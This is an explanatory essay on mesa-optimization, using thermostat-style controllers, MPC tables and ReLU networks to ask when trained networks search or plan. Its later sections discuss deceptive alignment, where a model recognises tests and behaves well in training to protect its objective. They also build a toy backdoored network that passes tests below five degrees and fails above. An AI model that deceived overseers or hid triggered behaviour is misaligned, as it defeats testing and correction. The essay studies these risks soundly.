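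It can also be hard to say whether an objective is empty. In the room, u + 1.5x equals x⁺ + 0.5x, so the apparently trivial cost also penalizes any departure from a path on which the error changes sign and halves at each step. Somebody might want that, perhaps to exercise the machine in both directions. The engineer can't tell from the number 1.5 whether anyone did, and would need other evidence, such as a second controller by the same designer for a different room.

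### Why the gain has no mesa-objective

The gain runs no search, so it has no mesa-objective. The hand-written solver is not a mesa-optimizer either, but its stored cost plays the role in its computation that a mesa-objective plays in a mesa-optimizer's, so the two kinds of objective can be compared.

The behavioral objective depends on both the gain and the plant. If the machine wears down to half strength, the controller is unchanged and its gain is still 0.618, but the ratio for which that gain is optimal falls from 1 to 0.55. At twice the original strength, the room still settles, but the gain is not optimal for any cost of this form.

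When the input drops to half strength, a solver with a corrected model changes its gain to 0.781 but keeps its cost ratio of 1. Knowing its cost therefore helps an observer predict what it will do. For the fixed gain, knowing the cost x² + u² helps the observer predict only what the designer would build next.

Hubinger and colleagues write that the mesa-objective, not the training objective, determines a mesa-optimizer's behavioral objective. The solver's behavior also depends on its model. When the machine is weak and the model is outdated, the solver applies the old gain of 0.618. Someone who inferred its goal from this behavior, using the correct plant, would wrongly conclude that its ratio is 0.55, when the ratio in its memory is still 1.

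### What the table adds

The table for the room follows the gain up to an error of 1.618 degrees and then stays at full power. An engineer would read this kink as a limit on the machine, correctly in this case, but a machine without limits could have the same table.

Consider a designer who looks one step ahead and charges u² for effort. For a forecast error y, the charge is 1.618y² up to 0.618 degrees and 2|y| − 0.618 beyond that, so large errors are less expensive than a quadratic cost would make them. At a present error of three degrees, this designer minimizes

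u² + 2(3 + u) − 0.618,

and the best input is −1. The best input is also −1 at ten degrees, because cooling by one more degree always saves the same amount. Below 1.618 degrees the best input is −0.618x. The table is identical, but its flat parts now express a preference instead of a limit. The engineer could distinguish the two cases by checking what the machine can deliver.

Tables for plants with several states can reveal more about the weights. The cart on its rail has two states, position p and velocity v, and its state weights are three numbers, for p², v² and the product pv. The gain has only two numbers, so a range of costs can produce the same gain. *On the general inverse problem of optimal control theory* (Casti, 1980) gives conditions under which two costs lead to the same feedback law for a fixed plant.

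With the two-step horizon, for example, the following two costs give the same rule near the target, apart from rounding. The rules far from the target differ:

| Cost per step | Rule near the target | Rule far short of the target |
|---|---|---|
| p² + v² + u² | −0.286p − v | 0.25 − 0.25p − v |
| 0.72p² + 1.08v² + 0.4pv + u² | −0.286p − v | 0.30 − 0.26p − 1.03v |

An engineer can distinguish between these costs with the whole table but not with the gain alone, because the table's outer row is a second rule derived from the same weights. Given the plant, the limits, the horizon and the weight on effort, the outer row determines all three state weights.

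The cart's table also contains a clue about the horizon. Its rule changes at positions where the present input is within its limits, because the limit affects the next input. With the same kind of cost and limits, a one-step horizon would have produced a single rule, clipped at full power. The room's table is the same at every horizon, so it contains no such clue.

A sequence of gains can help in the same way. *Inverse Quadratic Optimal Control for Discrete-Time Linear Systems* (Zhang, Umenberger and Hu, 2018) studies finite-horizon plans, in which the gain changes from step to step. It fixes the weight on effort, puts no weight on the final state and takes the plant as known. If the plan is long enough compared with the number of states, only one matrix of state weights can have produced the whole sequence. MPC applies only the first gain of each plan, so an engineer who finds a single stored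 gain lacks most of the sequence that this result requires.

### Whether a controller must contain a model

The stored gain does not contain a copy of the plant's equation, but people have long disagreed about whether it must still contain a model of the plant in some sense.

In one online discussion, a writer with experience in control argued that thermostats and cruise controls contain no model. A model, on this view, has parts that correspond to parts of what it represents and are related in the same way. A thermostat's rule, to turn the heat on below one temperature and off above another, corresponds to nothing in the house. The designer may have used a model, but did not put it into the device. The writer thought people say "implicit model" when they expect to find a model and find none.

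Critics proposed a weaker definition, under which a controller contains a model if knowing the controller makes the environment easier to describe. One critic also argued that implicit models are useful for repairs, because when a device fails, an engineer can work out what its design assumes about the world and look for the false assumption.

The gain contains no model by the first definition, but it contains a little of one by the second. If the engineer knows only that the plant has the form x⁺ = x + bu and that the gain of 0.618 makes the room settle, b must lie between 0 and 3.24. If the engineer also knows that the gain is optimal for some cost with positive weights, b must be below 1.618. If the engineer knows that the cost was x² + u², b must be 1.

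An older argument that controllers contain models is the good regulator theorem, which Conant and Ashby published in 1970. People often summarize it as the claim that every good controller must be a model of the system it controls. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, say that it proves much less. Under strong assumptions, a controller that makes its environment as predictable as possible must follow a deterministic rule, which the theorem's interpreters then call a model. The rule could even prescribe the same action in every state.

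Participants in another discussion disagreed about whether the theorem covers thermostats. The theorem describes a regulator that observes a disturbance and responds, while a thermostat measures the temperature it controls. Some thought one could handle the resulting loop by treating each moment as a separate step, but others did not accept this.

### Agents that can pursue many goals

Richens and colleagues study agents that accept goals as inputs, rather than a single controller. Planning takes a model and a goal and produces a policy. Inverse reinforcement learning takes a policy and a model and finds the goal. Their result covers the remaining case, in which the model is recovered from a policy and its goals.

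They assume an environment with finitely many states, in which the agent sees the current state and can get from any state to any other. Each action leads to the possible next states with fixed probabilities. A goal is a sequence of subgoals, or a choice between several such sequences. For every goal with up to n subgoals, the agent's chance of success must be at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance.

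In the proof, an observer offers the agent choices. Suppose that pressing a button starts a machine with a probability of 0.7, and the observer wants to discover this probability. The observer asks the agent to make the machine start either at most r times or more than r times in ten attempts. The agent's first action shows which result it is pursuing. For r = 6, "more than r" has a 65 percent chance, so a perfect agent chooses it. For r = 7, the chance is 38 percent, so the agent chooses "at most r" instead. From this change alone, the observer can tell that the probability lies between about 0.65 and 0.74. With 100 attempts, the range would be about one percentage point wide.

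Imperfect agents reveal less. In general, the estimate of a probability P is off by at most

√(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))).

If P = 0.7, the goals have up to 101 subgoals and the agent succeeds half as often as the best possible one, the error is at most 0.09. This limit shrinks as the goals get longer, so even an agent that often fails must encode an accurate model if it can handle long enough goals.

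Richens and colleagues also tested a version of the method on agents in a random environment with 20 states and five actions. All the agents failed completely at some goals, which violates the theorem's assumption. The recovered models still had low average errors, which fell as the agents learned to handle longer goals.

*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the theorem to partially observed environments and to agents that randomize their choices. Randomizing therefore doesn't let an agent avoid encoding its environment, although it makes the estimates less accurate. The paper also shows that competence at a much smaller set of goals is enough.

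The theorem does not apply to an agent that is optimal only for goals it must reach immediately after its first action, since its policy contains no information about the probabilities. This exception does not carry over to quadratic costs, where the size of an input is informative. With a known cost of u² + (x⁺)², the best one-step gain for x⁺ = x + bu is b / (1 + b²), so a gain of 0.4 means that b is either 0.5 or 2.

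### Reading the plant from a family of gains

The theorem does not apply to the fixed gain, which has only one goal. It does not strictly apply to a list of gains either, because the room's temperature is continuous and its transitions are not random. But the algebra for such a list is short enough to check directly.

Suppose the engineer knows only that the plant has the form x⁺ = ax + bu. A single gain is not enough to find both numbers, even if the weights are known. Two plants can share one gain and differ in the next:

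| Plant | Gain for x² + u² | Gain for x² + 10u² |
|---|---|---|
| x⁺ = x + u | 0.618 | 0.270 |
| x⁺ = 1.2x + 1.49u | 0.618 | 0.382 |

Each gain K with a known ratio q/r gives one equation:

a² − 1 − (q/r)b² + ab((q/r)/K − K) = 0.

For the room's two gains, the equations are a² − 1 − b² + ab = 0 and a² − 1 − 0.1b² + 0.1ab = 0. Subtracting one from the other gives a = b, and then a² = 1. The plant is therefore either x⁺ = x + u or x⁺ = −x − u. The engineer can rule out the second, because the error would then change sign at every step with the machine off. So the engineer can work out the plant from two gains with known weights, but not from one.

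The engineer needs to know which weights belong to which gain. Without these labels, 0.618 and 0.270 also fit the plant x⁺ = x + 0.5u, with weight ratios of 0.55 and 0.08. A complete family of unlabeled gains still constrains a and b, since the gain approaches a/b as the weight on effort approaches zero. For the room, the gains range from 0 to 1, so a equals b. For the doubling plant, they range from 1.5 to 2, and these two limits determine a and b up to a common sign.

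Changing the setpoint reveals less about the model than changing the weights does. The doubling plant's rule u = 0.516s − 1.516x gives an input of −s when the state x is at the setpoint s. If this input holds the plant there, b must equal a − 1. The room stays at a new setpoint with no input, so its a must be 1, but b, the strength of its actuator, could have any value that keeps the closed loop stable.

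A controller that stores a list of gains with their weights doesn't forecast anything, and none of its numbers has to equal a or b, but an observer can still calculate both. Richens and colleagues similarly caution that their theorem proves that the policy encodes a model, but not that the agent uses one to plan. The writer who denied that thermostats contain models could accept the theorem and still say that no part of such a list represents the plant. The terminology is still loose, and *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) notes that even action policies can be viewed as implicitly containing a model of the world.

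The model an observer recovers may also be false. If an electrician swaps the machine's wires, the two stored gains still imply x⁺ = x + u, as the designer believed, although the plant is now x⁺ = x − u. Richens and colleagues exclude this case by requiring the agent to succeed in its actual environment. If the agent's choices only have to be good according to its own model, the same procedure recovers that model, whether or not it is true.

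## What the two controllers imply for mesa-optimizers in trained networks

An engineer derives the gain and the table from a known model, whereas training produces a mesa-optimizer. Neural networks trained to imitate MPC lie between these cases. Training sets their parameters, but the engineer knows which rule they are supposed to compute and can measure how closely they follow it.

### Networks that imitate MPC

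Many of these networks consist of rectified units. Such a unit multiplies its inputs by stored weights, adds a constant, and outputs the result if it is positive and zero otherwise. In symbols, relu(z) = max(0, z). Two units reproduce the room's clipped gain exactly:

u = relu(1 − 0.618x) − relu(−1 − 0.618x) − 1.

When the room is one degree too warm, the first unit outputs 0.382 and the second outputs 0, so the input is −0.618. When it is three degrees too warm, both units output 0 and the input is −1. When it is three degrees too cold, they output 2.854 and 0.854, and the input is 1. Each row of the room's table corresponds to a different set of active units, so the network needs no separate step to find the row.

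Karg and Lucia (2018) prove in *Efficient Representation and Approximation of Model Predictive Control Laws via Deep Learning* that networks of rectified units can represent any explicit MPC table exactly. Every continuous rule made of affine pieces is the difference between two convex ones. Each convex rule is the maximum of several affine functions, which a narrow network can compute if it has enough layers. The formula for the room is already a difference of this kind. The theorem guarantees that suitable parameters exist, but not that training finds them. In a small example with five regions, they trained two networks until the largest error fell below 0.001 and counted that as exact.

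In their larger tests, the networks only approximate the exact controller. One plant has two masses connected by springs, with four states and one limited force. Its exact table has 2,317 regions and takes 692 kilobytes. Karg and Lucia solved the MPC problem for 25,952 states and trained a network with six layers of six units to reproduce the answers. This network has 247 parameters and takes 1.93 kilobytes. In 10,000 simulated runs, it took on average 1.5 percent longer than the exact controller to bring the masses to their target. A slightly larger network with all its units in one layer took 12.5 percent longer. Depth helps because the number of affine pieces a network can represent may grow exponentially with the number of layers, while the number of parameters grows only linearly.

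Li and You (2026), in *ReLU Networks for Model Predictive Control*, prove a limit on how far a trained network can deviate from the rule it imitates. Their first plant has two states, inputs between −1 and 1, and an MPC table of 115 regions. They trained a network with 177 parameters on a version of the MPC rule that stays slightly inside the input limits, so that a small error cannot push the input over them. Using an exact optimization method, they then showed that the network's input differs from the MPC input by at most 0.0009 over a whole set of starting states, not only at test points. From this they prove that the plant converges to a small set around the target. Their general theorem gives a network size that is guaranteed to be sufficient, but for this plant that size is about 10¹⁵ parameters, vastly more than the 177 in the trained network.

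Even a very small error in a network's output can matter. For a plant with 12 states, whose exact table is impractical to compute, Li and You trained networks with 77,187 parameters. Starting far from the target, the networks trained for a uniform error bound had a control cost only about 0.01 percent higher than MPC's. Starting very close to it, they accumulated about 340 and 560 times MPC's cost over 1,000 steps, because they settled slightly off target. The same would happen in the room if a network always added 0.001 to the correct input. The temperature would settle 0.0016 degrees too high, and the cost would keep accumulating. Li and You suggest building the LQR gain into the network, since MPC uses that gain near the target, and training only the remainder.

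### A stored rule and a solver in the same network

Karg and Lucia's network has 247 parameters, far fewer than the number of regions in the table it approximates, so it can't store a separate rule for each region and must compute its answers from something more compact. But its size does not show whether that computation resembles a solver's.

The room's two-unit network can be described equally well as storing the clipped gain or as running a solver for the one-step problem. The solver starts from a guess of zero and takes one gradient step of size 1/5.236, which gives −0.618x. It then uses two rectified units to clip the result to the limits. Written as a network, the solver has the same formula and parameters as the clipped gain, so even someone who can read every parameter has no reason to prefer either description.

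A solver that takes several steps has a different internal structure from the two-unit network. With three steps of size 0.2, it needs three pairs of units, each of which receives the temperature and the previous guess. The control input it finally computes differs from the two-unit network's by at most about 0.0001, so a test that allows errors as large as Li and You's would not distinguish them.

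Changing a number while each network runs distinguishes the two, as it did for the iterative solver and the stored gain. Suppose the room is one degree too warm. If an experimenter adds 0.5 to the output of the first unit in the small network, the control input changes from −0.618 to −0.118. If the experimenter instead adds 0.5 to the first guess in the three-step network, the later steps correct it and the control input is −0.617. This test is easy here because the experimenter knows which number is the guess. In a large trained network, someone first has to find out whether there is such a number, and where it is.

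Training that scores only the control inputs gives both networks the same score, so which network it produces depends on its inductive bias and on how easily it can find each one.

### When training favors search

Hubinger and colleagues offer a simple model of when training would produce a network that searches. It measures optimization in bits, where one bit halves the set of remaining options. The training process has P bits to spend, and the environment consists of N different situations. Training can spend its bits on tuning rules for these situations or on building a search procedure into the network. If the network is to contribute x bits of search in each situation, building that ability costs f(x) bits. (Here x has nothing to do with the room's temperature.) Training divides whatever is left among the N situations, so each situation receives

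(P − f(x)) / N + x

bits in total. The model assumes that training chooses the x that makes this total largest.

Suppose that the budget P is 1,000. A network without search requires nothing extra, so f(0) = 0, and a network with x > 0 bits of search requires f(x) = 100 + 10x. The budget then allows at most 90 bits of search.

| Number of situations N | Bits per situation, rules only | Most bits per situation with search |
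|---|---|---|
| 5 | 200 | Just under 180 |
| 10 | 100 | 90 |
| 12 | 83 | 90 |
| 20 | 50 | 90 |
| 100 | 10 | 90 |

Tuned rules do better for up to 11 situations and search does better for 12 or more, because a tuned rule helps in only one situation while a search procedure works in all of them. Hubinger and colleagues note that the network's computing power also limits how much search it can do. If it can manage only 40 bits of search, the best total for 20 situations is 65 bits, with 40 from search and 25 from tuned rules, so the model predicts a hybrid.

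The argument assumes that each situation requires a completely distinct policy, which is false for the room. If every temperature counts as a situation, N is infinite, stored rules receive no bits, and the model predicts search. But without limits, a single gain is optimal at every temperature, so all the tuning of that gain helps everywhere. With limits, three rules are enough. Dividing the 1,000 bits by the number of distinct rules instead of the number of situations gives 1,000 bits for the gain and 333 for each rule in the table, both far more than search provides.

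Counting the rules can still exaggerate the advantage of search. Dividing the bits among the 2,317 regions for the two masses would leave less than half a bit for each, but the 247-parameter network works well in nearly all of them because neighboring pieces share parameters. The advantage depends on how much the situations have in common, which the model leaves out. Hubinger and colleagues call the definition of N somewhat vague, since one can divide an environment into situations at many levels.

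A reader of the paper criticized another assumption, that building a search procedure is equally hard in every environment. They pointed out that many hard problems become easy when they have special structure, so a good search procedure has to contain knowledge about its domain. A coauthor agreed that the difficulty varies somewhat but expected the amount of optimization needed to vary more.

The model supports computing at runtime, but search is only one way to do that. If 20 rooms have different actuators and electricity prices, each needs its own gain, and storing the gains takes more space as the number of rooms grows. A network could instead take b and r as inputs and calculate the gain from a formula. This would save as much storage as search, but the network would never compare two actions.

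### Description length and computing time

Hubinger and colleagues have a second argument, which can apply even when there is only one situation. Training tends to favor simple networks, and a search procedure may be a short description of complicated behavior. In their example, a network must get through one long maze, and a list of every turn may be longer than a general path-finding program. If the maze has 1,000 junctions with two choices each, the list takes 1,000 bits, and any path-finding program shorter than that is simpler. A training process that selected for the shortest program would then produce a network that could solve every maze, even though it was trained on only one.

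A preference for fast programs has the opposite effect, because training would do more of the computation in advance and leave less for runtime. Hubinger and colleagues therefore expect a penalty on program length to favor mesa-optimizers and a penalty on running time to disfavor them. They conjecture that the smallest possible circuit for a problem can never be a mesa-optimizer.

The LQR gain for the room is shorter and faster than the solver, so neither a preference for short programs nor a preference for speed would produce a solver. In the tests by Schaller and colleagues, the table was faster than the solver for both problems, so a preference for speed would favor the table each time. The table was smaller than the solver for the plant with six states but larger for the seven stocks, so a preference for short programs would favor the table for the plant and the solver for the stocks.

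According to *Gradient descent doesn't select for inner search*, the argument from length misdescribes how deep learning works. Human programmers look for short programs because their own time is expensive, and they often accept one that wastes the computer's time. Gradient descent adjusts the parameters of a computation whose size and number of steps are already fixed, so a shorter description has no benefit. Search also takes up calculations and memory that the network could have used for a better direct rule. The essay says that nobody really knows what kind of program gradient descent favors, but that it is much less likely to involve search than people commonly believe, and might well be a diffuse collection of heuristics or something for which people have no good intuitions.

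The essay includes exceptions to its argument. Some tasks, such as finding a way through randomly generated mazes, offer few shortcuts, so search may be worth the computation. Evolution did produce brains that plan, but it had to fit its instructions into a genome, which created pressure to keep them short. The argument also gives no reason to doubt that a network could steer toward a goal without searching.

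One commenter replied that gradient descent may favor simple behaviors without measuring the length of their descriptions. If more parameter settings produce simple behaviors than complicated ones, training that starts from a random setting is more likely to reach a simple one. The essay's author doubted that this effect is strong in general. For example, if the network is a single square matrix, almost every setting produces a behavior with no description shorter than the matrix.

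### Mesa-search, mesa-control and competent policies

Both arguments are specifically about search, but Demski thinks the term "mesa-optimizer" should cover more. In *Gradations of Inner Alignment Obstacles*, he calls a trained system a mesa-searcher if it runs an internal optimization algorithm, and a mesa-controller if it steers effectively toward an objective by any method. Mesa-searchers are also mesa-controllers, as are systems that work like thermostats or have memorized effective responses. If the room's controllers had been produced by training, the solver would be a mesa-searcher, while the gain, the table and the two-unit network would only be mesa-controllers.

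Demski proposes to include the whole range from brute-force search to lookup tables in the definition. His main reason is that two equally effective systems are equally worrying if their consequences are the same. If systems without search turn out to be less dangerous, they are an easier case of the same problem. He also sees no clear place to draw a line within the range.

Richard Ngo objected that the new term covers any highly competent policy. One reader preferred to say "competent policy" and to add, where it matters, whether the policy searches, learns, does both or does neither. This wording makes it clear that searching systems are a special case of competent policies. It also lets people describe what a gain does without first deciding whether it is an optimizer.

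In response, Demski added a condition that a mesa-controller must not be totally myopic, meaning that it must in some sense look beyond the present step. He wanted to exclude systems that answer each question as well as possible without steering the world anywhere, but he did not define "myopic" exactly. In the room example, a gain of 0.5 is optimal for a designer who looks only one step ahead and weights all errors and effort equally, but it is also optimal over an infinite future for the cost 0.5x² + u². One therefore cannot tell from the gain whether it is myopic in this sense.

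*Gradations of Inner Alignment Obstacles* also considers the criterion that a system represents its objective explicitly, separately from its knowledge of the world. The program that recalculates its gain from a stored model and cost meets this criterion, but the stored gain does not. Demski suggests that this difference could matter because an error in a single stored objective consistently affects every action chosen with it. A system without an explicit objective may learn one bad habit, but there is little reason to expect its other mistakes to point in the same direction. He thinks this could be the basis for a successful theory, but still thinks the aim should be to prevent misaligned mesa-control in general.

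### Which risks need more than a fixed rule

A controller with no goal of its own may still give the room's owner the wrong result. Suppose an engineer trains a network on examples from an MPC controller with an effort weight of 1, but the owner's electricity price corresponds to a weight of 10. The network imitates its examples perfectly, so it learns a gain of 0.618 instead of the 0.270 that suits the owner's price. The owner's total cost is then 52 percent higher than necessary.

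Hubinger and colleagues define the outer alignment problem as the gap between the training objective and what the programmers intended. The inner alignment problem is the gap between the training objective and a mesa-objective. The network with the wrong gain has an outer alignment problem but cannot have an inner one in their sense, because it has no mesa-objective. Ensuring that a network does not search would therefore not fix this problem or lower the owner's electricity bill.

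A network without search can also learn behavior that serves the training objective only under training conditions. In one simple game, an agent needs keys to open chests. A small network that runs no explicit search can learn to go to the nearest key, which helps only while the agent still needs keys. Under the 2019 definition, this network is not a mesa-optimizer pursuing the wrong objective, though its failure would look much the same to an observer.

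Finding a new plan is harder for a fixed rule than for a solver. When the cart's brakes became weaker, the updated solver found the right moment to brake, while the old table kept applying the same rule. A trained system that could replan like this for many kinds of goals and obstacles might also find harmful plans that nobody had considered. Search alone would not give it this ability. One reader of the 2019 paper noted that search generalizes well only if the system can accurately determine its options, their consequences and the value of those consequences. The solver with the reversed actuator had the right options and values but a wrong model of the consequences, and it made the room warmer at every step.

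Deception, in the strong sense that Demski attributes to Hubinger, has further requirements. The system must have an objective that differs from the training objective and extends over many rounds of training. It must also understand that it is in training, and behave well in order to keep its objective from being changed. The two-unit network receives only one temperature as input. It has no information about training and no means of using such information.

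A fixed rule can still behave well in tests and badly afterwards. Adding a third unit to the room's network gives

u = relu(1 − 0.618x) − relu(−1 − 0.618x) − 1 + relu(x − 5).

This network behaves identically to the old one when the temperature is up to five degrees too warm, but at seven degrees too warm it heats at full power. If all the tests stay below five degrees, they will never reveal the third unit. Demski mentions backdoor attacks, in which somebody manipulates the training data to plant such behavior. But this network's failure at seven degrees does not depend on whether the engineer is watching. It also fails if the engineer tests it at seven degrees, whereas a strategic deceiver would try to recognize the test and pass it.

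A large enough table could in principle list a strategic deceiver's response to every situation. But something would first have to work out those responses, and ordinary training is unlikely to store good plans for an objective it never rewarded. Demski raises this as the main argument for worrying less about mesa-controllers. He replies that realistic networks compress what they learn instead of storing separate rows, and a compressed strategy can generalize wrongly to new situations. Some networks can also combine knowledge of a goal with knowledge of the world without searching, much as the gain formula combines weights with a model. He considers the separation between these two kinds of knowledge a critical ingredient of deception.

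The risks therefore call for different checks. An error bound of the kind Li and You calculate, covering all temperatures up to ten degrees, would reveal the fault in the three-unit network, and nobody would need to decide whether the network optimizes. The same check would miss the fault in the network with the wrong gain, because that network matches its examples and the examples are wrong. Such checks are unavailable for a large network whose correct behavior nobody can write down, which is one reason to look for planning inside it.

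### Evidence from inside trained networks

Some of the early evidence came from behavior alone. Researchers trained a recurrent network, which carries information from one time step to the next, on many different multi-armed bandits, then froze its parameters and gave it new bandits. The network still tried the arms and settled on the best one. Some people described this as a learning algorithm that had emerged by itself. A critic in the discussion of *Matt Botvinick on the spontaneous emergence of learning* replied that any good policy for this task must depend on what has happened so far, and considered the result almost no evidence of internal search.

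A table could produce the same result. With two levers that either pay or do not, each pull has four possible combinations of lever and result, so a table for ten pulls needs 349,525 rows, one for each possible history before a pull. The table would explore and then settle on the better lever while its stored numbers stayed the same.

In *Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent* (2023), von Oswald, Niklasson and colleagues studied small transformers, the type of network used in language models. Each transformer received pairs of numbers that followed an unknown linear rule and had to predict the number paired with a new one. The paper showed that one simplified layer can carry out a step of gradient descent on the prediction error, and that trained networks closely resembled this construction. For example, if 1 goes with 2 and 2 goes with 4, one step of size 0.4 from a slope of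 zero gives a slope of 2, so the prediction for 3 is 6.

We would not expect a table of memorized examples to match the construction. But the step is also a fixed formula that multiplies the numbers in each pair, averages the products and multiplies the average by 0.4. As with the room's two-unit network, "one step of a solver" and "a stored formula" describe the same calculation. The step's only objective is to fit the examples it is given, which is very different from a lasting goal in the world.

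Chess is a harder test, because Hubinger and colleagues had suggested that a network would plausibly have to learn something like a tree search to play it well. In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (2024), Jenner, Kapur and colleagues examined the network of the chess program Leela Chess Zero without the search program it normally runs with. They replaced the network's internal values for single squares and measured how much its choice of move changed. In certain positions, replacing the values for squares that would matter only for later moves had an unusually large effect. They also trained a probe, a small model that reads information from a network's internal values. In positions where the network found a single best line of play, the probe predicted the best move two turns ahead with 92 percent accuracy.

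If the network had only stored a move for each position, the squares of later moves would have had no special role in choosing the present one. The result is therefore evidence that the network looks ahead. It is weaker evidence of search, because a network can represent one promising continuation without comparing it with others.

The evidence from Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto marked squares, comes closer to showing search. In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) studied a recurrent network with no built-in planning procedure. Probes could read from its internal values where it was going to move and push boxes. When the researchers changed those values to represent a different plan, the network's behavior changed to match. The network also solved more puzzles when it had extra time to compute before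 moving, and its plans developed much like a search forward from the boxes and backward from their targets.

A plain table would have failed most of these tests, because extra time does not improve a stored row and a table has no intermediate plan for an experimenter to change. However, the five-row version of the room's explicit MPC table stores both inputs of a two-step plan, so a probe could read the second input before the machine applies it. Changing that stored input would have no effect, because the controller recalculates at the next step. Reading a future action from a system therefore does not show that the system uses it to choose the present one, so the interventions are the more important part of the Sokoban study.

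These experiments do not settle whether the networks meet the 2019 definition, because it also requires an explicitly represented objective, and a plan to push a box left is not a formula for scoring plans. *Clarifying mesa-optimization* considers it unhelpful to ask whether transformers "truly" do mesa-optimization and focuses on whether they can do the kind that could cause serious harm. It argues that they very likely cannot run procedures of variable length, such as tree search.

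For a transformer, that limit applies to a single pass through the network. Language models now often write a long chain of reasoning before they answer, and each pass can read what earlier passes produced. A model can propose an approach in writing, find a mistake and try another. Hubinger and colleagues had expected the ability to save and recall intermediate results to favor mesa-optimization, because it gives a network more time to finish a calculation. Such a model could carry out a search over many passes even if each pass were as fixed as a table lookup.
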